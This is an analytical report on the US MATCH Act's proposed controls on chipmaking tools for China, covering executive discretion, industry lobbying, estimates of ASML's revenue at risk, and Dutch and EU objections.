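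Better enforcement is a reasonable answer to the Megaspeed affair, in which investigators are looking for violations of existing rules, but it does not address the main complaint behind the MATCH Act, which is about activity that American rules allow. ASML can sell a less advanced immersion scanner to an older Chinese fab, and its Dutch engineers can repair a machine at SMIC, without breaking those rules.

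Some Democrats share Bessent's view that enforcement is the problem, but they see that as a reason to trust Commerce less. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick that the United States could not keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls". The committee announced the letter in *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026).

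Several EU trade ministers raised the bill with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer when he joined their meeting by video on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. Xinhua did not report whether Greer took a position. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese digest of foreign press reports, cited an unnamed senior European official as saying that the White House had responded to European questions about the bill by calling it Congress's own initiative.

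That reply, if the official described it accurately, is the only reported White House comment on the MATCH Act alone. It disclaims responsibility for the bill without opposing it. Lutnick may have to be more specific on 17 December, when the Senate Banking Committee expects him to testify.

### What Commerce has done by its own authority

Commerce does not appear to have published any new restriction on chipmaking tools in 2026, though it may have sent private letters to individual toolmakers.

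The administration's major chip rule of the year, on AI data centres and remote access, came on 16 November, the day after Bessent said that legislation was unnecessary. A note from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited". Bessent soon cited the curbs on remote access as a reason Congress did not need to restrict older Nvidia chips further. The administration may therefore have hoped that the rule would weaken support for the chip bills, although no official is on record as saying so.

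If the rule was meant to make the MATCH Act unnecessary, it failed. John Moolenaar, the cosponsor who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Congressional leaders later agreed on a package that included both the MATCH Act and further language on remote access. The rule could not have replaced the bill because it covered renting computing power, while the bill covered lithography machines.

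Commerce could do more about tools without Congress. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argued that China's new immersion lithography machines were not yet ready for production, that continued American and allied servicing was speeding up their development, and that existing export control rules already offered a response. If Chiu is right, Commerce has the legal means to deal with much of the problem the MATCH Act addresses.

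Defenders of discretion can argue that Commerce's existing powers make a new statute unnecessary. Supporters of the bill can reply that Commerce has had these powers for years, and allied engineers still work in China's advanced fabs.

### Keeping up with the technology

The administration has not published a case for keeping its discretion over tools, so the arguments for it have to come from how the controls work. One argument is that chipmaking changes faster than Congress can amend a law.

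For example, Baumgartner's substitute dropped cryogenic etching equipment from the named tools less than three weeks after he introduced the bill. BIS already restricts these tools when they are going to advanced fabs, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* points out, so the change mainly affected older production lines. If the first version had become law, BIS could not have made the same correction without Congress.

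The argument for keeping discretion applies only to loosening the controls below the bill's minimum, which the bill would forbid. BIS could still tighten them whenever it liked.

There could still be good reasons to loosen the controls. ChinaTalk judged that Chinese etching and deposition tools were already at or near the standard required for advanced chips, though perhaps slower and not yet available in sufficient numbers. Suppose by 2029 a Chinese company was making such a tool in volume and selling it to every fab in the country. An American control on the equivalent machine would then deny China little, while costing Applied Materials or Lam Research sales that help fund their research. BIS can now drop such a control on its own. Under the committee text, a tool in one of the listed groups would stay under a presumption of denial until the Act expired or Congress changed it.

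China is much further behind in immersion lithography than in etching, so a five-year minimum is less risky for scanners. A shorter statutory list would meet much of this objection.

### Making exceptions

Licences let officials approve part of an order, limit what the buyer does with it or require reports after delivery, instead of only allowing or blocking the whole sale. The AI chip programme is an example, although it does not involve chipmaking tools.

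After BIS moved H200 sales to case-by-case review, Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described by PBS News. Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions. A BIS spokesperson said applicants had to meet significant additional security requirements to qualify for case-by-case review.

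The same figures show why critics distrust the method. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, but the company announced this itself, while its licences were still valid.

For tools, the strength of the argument depends on the version of the bill. The policy of denial in the introduced text would have left almost no room for exceptions. A presumption of denial lets officials approve an unusual case, such as a replacement part that a fab needs to prevent a chemical leak, but Commerce would have to justify each exception.

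### Acting quickly on secret information

If an intelligence agency learns that a harmless-looking company is buying etching tools for SMIC, BIS can write to the supplier and require a licence immediately, without revealing how it knows. Congress could not pass a law in time, and the public debate would warn the buyer.

This is a strong argument for giving BIS emergency powers, but the MATCH Act would not take them away, and BIS could still send the letter. The bill would be an obstacle only if intelligence gave officials a reason to allow a restricted sale, such as to follow a shipment and identify the people behind a smuggling network. Even then, the committee text would let officials approve the export as an exception.

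Officials who can act quickly might not do so. Bessent said in November that Treasury, State and Defense had wanted for months to add Megaspeed to an export control list (Broadband Breakfast, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Lutnick had stalled curbs on Nvidia's sales to China even though Trump had approved action three times. Commerce disputes that account.

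Both stories concern AI chips, and Bessent was criticising a colleague in the middle of a scandal. But if either is broadly correct, the president's discretion can in practice give one department the power to delay. A deadline in law would give the other departments a date to hold Commerce to.

### Offering terms to allies

Under the current system, American diplomats can settle for part of what they want. They could, for example, let ASML keep servicing older machines if the Dutch government stopped all new sales of immersion scanners. They could also give Japan more time than the Netherlands if the Japanese government feared Chinese retaliation.

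The MATCH Act would let officials offer incentives, and ChinaTalk found that the Senate version emphasizes them more than the House version does. But the bill sets most of what the allies must do in return. If a government accepts half of the American request, officials cannot certify that it has aligned its controls unless they stretch the phrase "the same practical effect". Without that certification, they would have to impose American controls on a partner that had just made a concession.

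Supporters answer that officials have had this flexibility for years and have not closed the gap in servicing. ChinaTalk makes this argument and notes that talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments go back at least to the Biden administration. Diplomacy kept every EUV machine out of China and later stopped sales of the best immersion scanners, but it did not stop the repair of machines that Chinese fabs already had. A deadline seems most useful for repairs, which the allies have had little reason to restrict.

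### Trading controls with Beijing

Discretion also lets the president offer China looser export controls in exchange for concessions. The administration did this when it suspended the affiliates rule in return for relief on rare earths.

Critics of such deals say that security controls should not be traded for concessions. If selling a machine to SMIC would help China's armed forces, it would still help them whatever China conceded in return. And if China obtains relief by restricting mineral exports, it has a reason to restrict them again.

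Controls on chipmaking tools are an especially poor choice to suspend in a temporary deal, because a lithography machine delivered during the suspension could keep producing chips long after BIS restored them. Under present rules, Dutch engineers might even be free to maintain the machine.

ChinaTalk also argues that the bill might help the president get better results in talks with China, because he could not give the controls away. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the other side has less reason to press for a concession when it can see that a negotiator is unable to make one.

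Suppose that lifting a tool control would do the United States five units of harm, and that a Chinese ban on rare earth exports would do eight. If the president can lift the control, China can threaten the ban, and giving in would harm the United States less than refusing. If lifting the control requires an act of Congress, the threat is much less likely to succeed. The ban would also reduce Chinese exporters' sales, so China has less reason to threaten it.

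The same law could also block a deal that would benefit the United States. Suppose China threatened nothing and offered a concession worth eight units to the United States in return for lifting the control. A president bound by the law would have to refuse, even though accepting would leave the country three units better off. Binding the president therefore helps when China makes threats but hurts when it offers a real concession. The affiliates deal looks more like the response to a threat, because China gave up restrictions it had only recently created.

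Bessent has described the advantage when discussing the COINS Act, a law on American investment in Chinese technology. According to ChinaTalk, he thanked Congress for the law, called it "another arrow in our quiver" and said that, as the lead economic negotiator with China, he found it "very useful" to be able to refer things to Congress. ChinaTalk compares this to a good-cop, bad-cop routine in which Congress takes the blame.

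Bessent was not talking about chipmaking tools, and his November remark that no legislation was needed suggests the opposite view. But the two statements are compatible, because an official can prefer to keep his options open and still use a restriction once Congress has passed it. His public opposition might even help him convince Chinese negotiators that the restriction was not his idea.

### How far the bill would tie the president's hands

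The argument works only if Chinese officials believe the administration has no other way to give them what they want. ChinaTalk expected the administration to retain some discretion in how strictly it interpreted and enforced the law. The table shows how much discretion two versions of the bill would leave it.

| What Beijing might ask for | Introduced bill | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to buy an immersion scanner for an older Chinese-owned fab | No, because of the policy of denial | Only as an exception to the presumption of denial |
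| Licences for foreign engineers to service machines at SMIC | No, because of the policy of denial | Yes, unless officials read the reporting clause as requiring a presumption of denial |
| The removal of SMIC's factories from the strictest controls | No | No |
| A narrower definition of advanced chips | Yes, because BIS could amend its regulations | No, because the text fixes the definition as of 1 January 2026 |
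| Lenient treatment of an ally whose rules are weaker | Possible, through a generous finding of "the same practical effect" | Possible, in the same way |
| Easier licensing of AI chips, or a longer suspension of the affiliates rule | Yes | Yes |

The committee's concession on servicing has a drawback that its supporters rarely mention. Under the introduced bill, Bessent could truthfully have told a Chinese counterpart that no American official was allowed to approve repairs at SMIC. Under a licensing system he could not say that, and China could press for those licences in every round of trade talks. The December compromise may have the same weakness.

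If the Netherlands adopted matching controls, the Dutch government would decide on many of the licences, and Beijing might direct some of its demands and threats at The Hague instead.

The White House has reportedly told European officials that the bill is Congress's initiative, and this answer has a similar problem. It may spare the president an argument with them now, but if the bill passes, his diplomats will have to ask European governments for new controls at once. Allies that have heard the White House disown the bill may reasonably wonder how strictly it would enforce the deadline.

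### The risk to the truce

China might retaliate even if it accepted that Trump could not change the law, both to punish the United States for passing the MATCH Act and to discourage Congress from passing another law like it. Chow reported that Beijing had already denounced the chip bills in July. ChinaTalk acknowledges that China may not care which branch of government is responsible and may restrict rare earths anyway.

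ChinaTalk also cites historical precedents, including the Jackson–Vanik amendment, Congress's 1974 restrictions on Soviet trade, which it says caused little backlash. But in January 1975 Moscow refused to bring its trade agreement with Washington into force because of the new conditions, so the claim understates the backlash.

ChinaTalk suggests that, if the bill becomes law, China's response might depend on whether Trump vetoed it, signed it on its own or received it as part of the defence bill. The defence bill would give him the most plausible excuse, since he could say he had to sign it to fund the armed forces. That excuse would be weaker if he had already praised the chip measures, which gives the White House another reason to stay quiet.

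The current extension of the truce's export control measures runs out on 10 January 2027. If Trump signed the defence bill on 20 December 2026, the deadline for new tool controls would be about 19 May with a 150-day period, or about 17 August with a 240-day one. China would thus have to decide whether to continue its side of the truce before the MATCH Act had blocked any machines. It could retaliate immediately, or use the months before the deadline to stockpile tools and press the administration for lenient regulations.

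Some evidence suggests that the truce can survive new American controls. BIS issued its remote-access rule a week after China announced the latest extension, in the same week that Trump was due to meet Xi at the APEC summit. The administration evidently did not think every new restriction would end the truce. But the president can withdraw that rule if China's reaction is too severe, which he could not do with the MATCH Act.

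He would have to offer something else, and he could still use the affiliates rule or licences for Nvidia's H200, with the licences subject to whatever review Congress adds. A law protecting the tool controls could therefore increase the pressure on the administration to loosen its chip controls.

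## How toolmakers and chipmakers responded

The chip industry is divided over the MATCH Act because companies that sell tools to Chinese fabs would lose business, while companies that compete with those fabs would gain. ASML and Tokyo Electron have the most to lose. American toolmakers want foreign rivals to face the limits that American companies already face, but the bill would also reduce their own sales. Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, has reportedly pushed Congress to pass the bill.

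Some companies have stated their views publicly. For others, the evidence comes from unnamed people quoted in the press and from lobbying reports. US law requires lobbyists to report every quarter which issues they raised and how much they spent or earned, though one total often covers many subjects. These reports can confirm that a company lobbied on the bill, but lobbyists do not have to disclose which side they took.

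### American toolmakers and the level playing field

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have long complained that American rules stop them from doing work that ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to do. On 16 April, Karen Freifeld of Reuters wrote that US equipment makers still considered the playing field uneven after more than three years of talks with the Dutch and Japanese governments. The bill's sponsors adopted this argument. Senator Andy Kim said the bill "levels the competitive landscape", according to Manufacturing Dive, and Baumgartner's House substitute lists "a level global playing field" as one reason for aligning controls with allies.

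The complaint is fair, especially on servicing, but levelling the field this way would not bring the American companies new sales in China. Suppose an advanced SMIC fab wants $100 million of etching tools. Lam cannot fill the order today, but Tokyo Electron may be able to. Under the MATCH Act, Tokyo Electron normally could not fill it either. Both companies may currently supply the same tools to an older Chinese fab, but if the tools are on the bill's countrywide list, Lam would lose that customer.

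American toolmakers would benefit indirectly, because Tokyo Electron would earn less from China and have less to spend on competing with them in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The American companies therefore have reason to support the bill's demands on allies and to oppose its new countrywide controls.

Their lobbying fits that mixture of interests. Freifeld's Reuters report of 22 April, *Micron pushes US Congress to crack down on chip tool sales*, cited one unnamed source who said all three companies were lobbying on the bill. *Micron Reportedly Urges Tighter U.S. Chip Equipment Curbs on China* (2026), from the news service of the market research firm TrendForce, described toolmakers as seeking relief from the bill.

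Legis1, a political data service, found that Applied Materials reported $60,000 a quarter and KLA $50,000 a quarter for lobbying on export controls and chipmaking technology between April 2025 and early 2026. Tanielian's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the second quarter of 2026, lists the MATCH Act by bill number. The report was apparently filed for KLA, since it describes the work in the same terms.

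China provides 30% or more of toolmakers' revenue, according to Tom's Hardware, which reported that these companies earned their combined $19 billion there in 2025 despite a 34% fall in direct shipments from the United States. At Applied Materials, the largest of the three, China's share of quarterly revenue had already fallen from 45% to 31% in a year, to $2.2 billion of $7.2 billion, Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025.

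### ASML and its German suppliers

ASML declined to comment when Reuters asked about the revised bill in April. That month the Commerce Department posted photographs of ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, meeting Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Hess's *Lobbying Report* (2026), apparently filed for ASML, covers export control policy in the second quarter but does not mention the bill. According to Legis1, ASML reported $70,000 a quarter for similar work in the second half of 2025, before the bill existed.

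By October the company was openly opposed. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, criticised the bill on 14 October, when ASML published its third-quarter results, and hoped that American politicians would see after the November elections that it was a bad idea. As Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) reported, he argued that:

- the bill would restrict technology that is already 11 years old;
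- China already imports large numbers of 3nm and 4nm chips, which are more advanced than anything this technology is normally used to make;
- controls of this kind cannot realistically stop China's technological development;
- the bill might lead Chinese companies to copy Western technology illegally at a faster rate.

Chinese fabs use old immersion scanners to make 7nm chips, so the age of the technology is a weak objection. The point about imports is better, because a Chinese company that can buy a 3nm chip abroad has less need of a 7nm chip from SMIC. But imports depend on smuggling or on licences that Washington can withdraw, while a scanner in Shanghai can keep working for years.

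Dassen's prediction about Chinese rivals is harder to reconcile with Fouquet's remarks. Dassen told reporters that the bill would speed up the development of competing Chinese technology, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times. But Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reported that Fouquet thought Chinese lithography companies were no threat to ASML because they had made little progress and lacked motivation.

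The two views are compatible if a ban would give Chinese companies the motivation they have lacked. But if those companies have made little progress, Chinese fabs still depend on ASML, and that dependence is the sponsors' main reason for restricting its machines.

In September 2024, Fouquet also called US restrictions increasingly "economically motivated" and said they were getting harder to justify on national security grounds (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”*). Some of the sponsors' arguments support this view, including their hope that future growth in chip manufacturing will go to the United States and its allies.

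ASML could also face legal trouble in China if it complied. IO+ reported that China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to follow foreign sanctions. If ASML had agreed to maintain a scanner for several years, obeying an American order to stop could violate Chinese rules.

The bill also affects ASML's suppliers, including the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, warned that the American measures would put a disproportionate burden on European technology companies and could disrupt chip supply chains, according to a Politico report relayed by Xinhua. Zeiss is directly exposed because immersion scanners need its lenses and, under the committee text, officials would have to consider optics as a possible chokepoint. Trumpf is best known in the chip industry for the lasers that drive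 ASML's EUV light sources. It probably has less to lose, since ASML already cannot sell EUV machines to China. Xinhua's account includes no statement from Trumpf.

### Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon

The unnamed source who told Reuters about the American toolmakers' lobbying said Tokyo Electron was lobbying too, but did not say what changes it wanted. If the bill worked as intended, Tokyo Electron would lose the sales and servicing that give it an advantage over Lam and Applied Materials in China.

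*New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, identified Nikon and Canon as targets of the bill alongside ASML. Nikon makes immersion scanners and would face the countrywide control on them. Canon's lithography machines use older methods, so that control would not cover them. But Canon could lose orders from covered facilities, where the bill restricts nearly every product.

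### Micron and its Korean competitors

Micron competes with the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, two of the Chinese companies whose factories the bill covers. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Micron was "a driving force" behind the legislation. They said it had warned lawmakers that China could come to dominate memory chips as it had solar energy, and that this was a matter of national security. Micron did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

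Micron was involved before Baumgartner introduced the bill. Its representatives spoke with lawmakers throughout the drafting, according to Freifeld's sources. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, held a private roundtable with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee about a month before the April markup, and a similar one in March with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed in December to let the bill into the defence package, but no report links his decision to the March meeting.

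The lobbying records support the press account but don't confirm every part of it. Hill East Group (2026), an outside lobbying firm, reported receiving $30,000 from Micron for the second quarter and listed the MATCH Act as the only bill. Its lobbyists included John Katko, a former Republican congressman from the part of New York where Micron is building a very large fab. Micron (2026) reported spending another $670,000 on its own lobbying in the same quarter. It described the subject as advanced manufacturing and American competitiveness, so the share spent on the MATCH Act is unknown.

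Micron also has natural allies among the sponsors. James Risch represents Idaho, where the company has its headquarters, and Chuck Schumer represents New York. John Mannion, a Democratic cosponsor in the House, represents the area around the New York site. Jobs in their constituencies would give all three a reason to listen to Micron, apart from their views on China.

Micron could benefit in two ways. CXMT and YMTC would find it harder to expand, which would leave more of the memory market to others. Toolmakers might also be able to send Micron some of the scarce machines that Chinese fabs had ordered.

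Samsung and SK Hynix dominate the memory market. Business Post, a Korean newspaper cited by TrendForce, expected the two South Korean companies to benefit more than Micron because of their larger market shares. But both have memory fabs in China, and the newspaper warned that they might lose money there, depending on the final rules. The House texts exempt those existing plants but not new ones.

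### Trade bodies with members on both sides

SEMI, the main trade body for companies that supply chip factories, has to represent several of these interests. Companies on the tax committee that signed a SEMI letter to Congress include ASML, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam, and the chipmakers Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix. SEMI (2026) reported spending $470,000 on lobbying in the second quarter. The report lists the whole MATCH Act among dozens of subjects, from tariffs to chemical rules, and does not state a position on it.

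In a statement about tariffs, SEMI called for "clear, consistent, and predictable trade policy". Both sides of the MATCH Act debate could use that phrase, because a statute would be more predictable than rules an administration can change overnight but could make the loss of a market more certain.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Micron, represents chipmakers in Washington. Isaacs's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed by the SIA's head of government affairs, lists the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and related amendments to the defence bill. It does not indicate whether the association supported any of them.

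A narrower group, the Coalition of Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers, paid the law firm Akin Gump $130,000 in the same quarter to lobby on export controls. Akin Gump (2026) did not name the coalition's members or the MATCH Act in its report. One of the lobbyists it listed, Reginald Babin, had been chief counsel to Schumer, a sponsor of the Senate bill.

### What the companies won in April

The bill as introduced on 2 April alarmed companies in the United States and abroad. One expert told Freifeld it was a "runaway train" because, besides making allies match American controls, it added new restrictions on whole countries and on companies with ties to the named firms. Two weeks later Baumgartner circulated a narrower draft, removing provisions that Tom's Hardware said had drawn significant opposition. Lobbying probably contributed to the changes, though neither account identifies which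 company asked for which change.

The revised draft dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, a small gain for Lam and Tokyo Electron, which make them. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* called the change "somewhat cosmetic" in view of existing controls. The change preserved sales to older production lines, but these are limited because the bill still covers YMTC facilities. YMTC is China's leading maker of flash memory and an obvious customer for the tools.

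The softer language on servicing helped ASML and Tokyo Electron more than American toolmakers, which gained little from it. If officials license Dutch and Japanese engineers but keep refusing Americans, the gap American companies complained about will remain.

Removing Hua Hong from the list of named companies received less attention but may have been worth more to toolmakers. All five large toolmakers benefited because they could keep selling Hua Hong's older fabs anything not on the countrywide list.

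Micron kept most of what it reportedly wanted, since CXMT and YMTC stayed in the bill. The bill also kept the countrywide control on immersion scanners, the provision most costly to ASML.

### How much ASML could lose

ASML's dependence on China is falling, mostly because its other customers are buying more. ASML (2026) reported total sales of €32.7 billion for 2025, and Tom's Hardware put China's share at around 30%, or roughly €9.8 billion. The company expects that share to be about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang. 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports guidance of €44 billion to €45 billion for total sales. At the midpoint, sales to China would be about €8.9 billion, only about a tenth less than in 2025, although ASML (2025) had warned of a significant fall.

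A rough estimate of what the bill could cost ASML in a year like 2026 needs four more assumptions:

1. Servicing in China brings in about €1.1 billion a year. IO+ gives a commonly cited range of $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and the calculation takes the middle at $1.15 to the euro.
2. Immersion scanners and servicing together make up half of ASML's Chinese sales. Bank of America analysts, cited in *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*, estimated that a full ban on both would cut total revenue by 14–15%, when China provided about 29% of it.
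3. Officials grant no exceptions.
4. ASML cannot sell the blocked machines to anyone else.

| Machines that ASML can no longer sell to China | Loss if servicing continues | Loss if servicing also stops |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners only | €3.4 billion (7.5% of sales) | €4.5 billion (10%) |
| All machines | €7.8 billion (17.5%) | €8.9 billion (20%) |

The first row is closer to the committee text, which controls immersion scanners countrywide but lets ASML sell many older machines to ordinary fabs. The actual loss would be somewhat higher, because covered facilities could not buy the older machines either. The second row resembles the Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma's warning that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

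IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk, but does not say who made the estimate. At the same exchange rate, that is about €7.8 billion, or most of ASML's business in China. The figure therefore also belongs with the second row. It is a reasonable upper figure for a near-total ban, but too high for a ban on immersion scanners alone.

The second assumption matters most. If Bank of America's 14–15% figure applied to a year in which China accounted for only 20% of sales, immersion scanners and servicing would make up almost three-quarters of the Chinese total. Losing both would cost about €6.5 billion instead of €4.5 billion.

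The servicing figure could also be too low. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned €3.29 billion worldwide from servicing and upgrading machines already sold. If China accounted for 20% of that, its annual servicing figure would be about €2.6 billion. The losses in the right-hand column would stay the same, but more of them would come from servicing. China's share is likely to be below 20%, however, because Chinese customers have no EUV machines and so probably buy fewer of the expensive upgrades.

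Bank of America estimated that ASML's operating profit would fall by 16–17%, slightly more than its sales, which implies that the blocked business is a little more profitable than the company's average.

### Would lost sales mean less research?

Toolmakers and their defenders often argue that revenue from sales in China pays for the research that keeps Western companies ahead. The argument is plausible in general, because toolmakers spend heavily on research years before they can sell the result. ASML expected to spend about €1.2 billion on research in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of nearly €5 billion a year.

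In 2026, however, ASML could lose all its Chinese sales without cutting its research budget. Its guidance implies a gross profit (sales minus the direct cost of the goods and services sold) of about €25 billion, at a margin of 56%. Losing all €8.9 billion of Chinese sales at the same margin would remove about €5 billion. The remaining €20 billion or so would exceed the roughly €17 billion of gross profit in 2025, which covered ASML's research and left a net profit of €9.6 billion.

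ASML would also probably find other buyers for many of the blocked machines. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reported that the company still could not meet demand in October, after raising its 2026 forecast in July to €43–45 billion, up from €34–39 billion in January. ASML planned to raise production capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026).

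The planned increase for 2027 covers immersion scanners as well as EUV machines, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). Customers expected shortages until at least 2028, and some were already discussing orders for 2029 and 2030. If the bill's controls began in mid-2027, ASML could therefore give many of China's delivery slots to chipmakers elsewhere. It could not reassign all of them, because a Chinese fab may want an older scanner that leading chipmakers do not need. Servicing income would be harder to replace, although its service engineers could help install machines in other countries.

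The evidence for American toolmakers is thinner. Fortune wrote that the industry's earlier warnings "rang hollow" because AI kept pushing its revenue to new records, but that the controls might be starting to hurt by February 2025. Applied Materials had just issued a weak forecast, citing the risk of new export controls, and its Chinese revenue had fallen by 25%. If that was a year-on-year fall, its sales outside China had grown by more than $1 billion in the same quarter, enough to cover the loss.

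Etching and deposition companies have more reason to worry than ASML because they face stronger Chinese competitors, which would pick up many of the lost orders. Chinese fabs buy large numbers of tools for making older chips, so these toolmakers might respond by spending less on developing them. Their most advanced research depends more on what chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States plan to build.

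The risk to research would grow if the AI boom ended while the controls were in force, which under the House texts could be any time in the next five years. Chinese customers have supported toolmakers through a weak market before. When memory makers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023 and early 2024, China's share of Applied Materials' revenue rose to 45%, and Chinese fabs accounted for most of ASML's immersion scanner sales in 2024. Some of those orders were probably stockpiling, but they still brought in money. In another downturn, toolmakers bound by the MATCH Act would have much less income from China.

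## Foreign governments' objections, and whether allies would align

The bill sets a deadline for foreign governments, whose companies would bear its costs. The Dutch government has opposed the bill since the spring, and other EU countries began to back the Dutch position in November. Japan has said very little in public. China has promised countermeasures and has new legal powers to punish foreign companies that help enforce another country's rules.

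### The Dutch case

Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma set out the Dutch position in two sets of written answers to members of parliament, dated 12 May (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, 2026) and 15 June (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026). He wrote that every country is responsible for its own export control law, so the Netherlands opposes the bill's extraterritorial reach, meaning the use of American law to control what Dutch companies sell from Dutch soil. He also wrote that the Netherlands shares its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology and has adopted its own controls.

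The second part of the argument is about method. Dutch export policy follows the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. According to Sjoerdsma, the regulation makes Dutch policy neutral between countries, requires officials to judge each application on its merits, and means that an export control is not an export ban. The MATCH Act, by contrast, calls for controls that name China and presume that applications will be refused.

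In practice, these principles leave more room to restrict exports than they seem to. Although no Dutch law bans the sale of EUV machines to China, ASML needs a licence for each machine, and the government has not issued a usable licence since 2019.

Sjoerdsma also argued that broad restrictions could cut chip companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade and investment less predictable. Members of the Dutch parliament went further in a letter to Congress in early December, arguing that Washington risks undermining the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

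The Dutch government describes its controls as "surgical" and says national security is decisive. But its letter on chip exports, published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2023), also lists avoiding unwanted strategic dependence and preserving Dutch technological leadership among the policy's aims. Dutch export controls therefore serve partly economic goals, and ASML's chief executive has complained that American ones do too.

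The Dutch government would rather agree on controls with as many countries as possible, including through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. But the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so it is a poor place to negotiate restrictions on China. The realistic alternative to the MATCH Act is private bargaining among a few governments, which is how the present rules came about.

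### The campaign to stop the bill

Dutch ministers first raised the bill in the United States when the king and queen visited in the spring. Sjoerdsma returned in June and met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress, as van Gerven reported in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (2026). NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described him as mainly irritated after talks with his American counterpart.

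On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far", according to Quell. He said that the plan to attach the MATCH Act to the defence bill had made the Act much more likely to be adopted, and that his main priority was to get it out of the defence bill (Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill*, 2026). The next day ten members of parliament proposed a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the Act's extraterritorial provisions.

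Sjoerdsma raised the issue at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported him, according to a Politico report relayed by Xinhua. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination with the United States "on an equal footing". The EU also said it shared an American security aim, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026).

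Šefčovič called the EU's existing controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). His defense does not answer the sponsors' main complaint, which is about sales and repairs that Dutch law permits.

French trade minister Nicolas Forissier was more cautious and said France would wait to see what Congress decided. Two days later, Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten, standing beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, called the bill "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026).

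On 4 December Jetten said his cabinet would send Congress its own letter, Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reported. Sjoerdsma then arranged, at short notice, another trip to the United States on 9 December. His spokeswoman cited the "urgency" of the matter, according to trend.at's *Niederländischer Minister will ASML-Beschränkung verhindern* (2026). By then leaders of both chambers had reportedly already agreed to include the bill.

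EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reported that the Dutch cabinet would also ask Washington not to apply the restrictions if they became law. That request would make sense only if the administration had a choice about applying them.

### Japan's position

The Japanese government does not appear to have published a position on the bill, although Japanese companies have a lot at stake. Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon, Screen Holdings and Advantest sell equipment to Chinese fabs, according to The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment*. Japan has controlled exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

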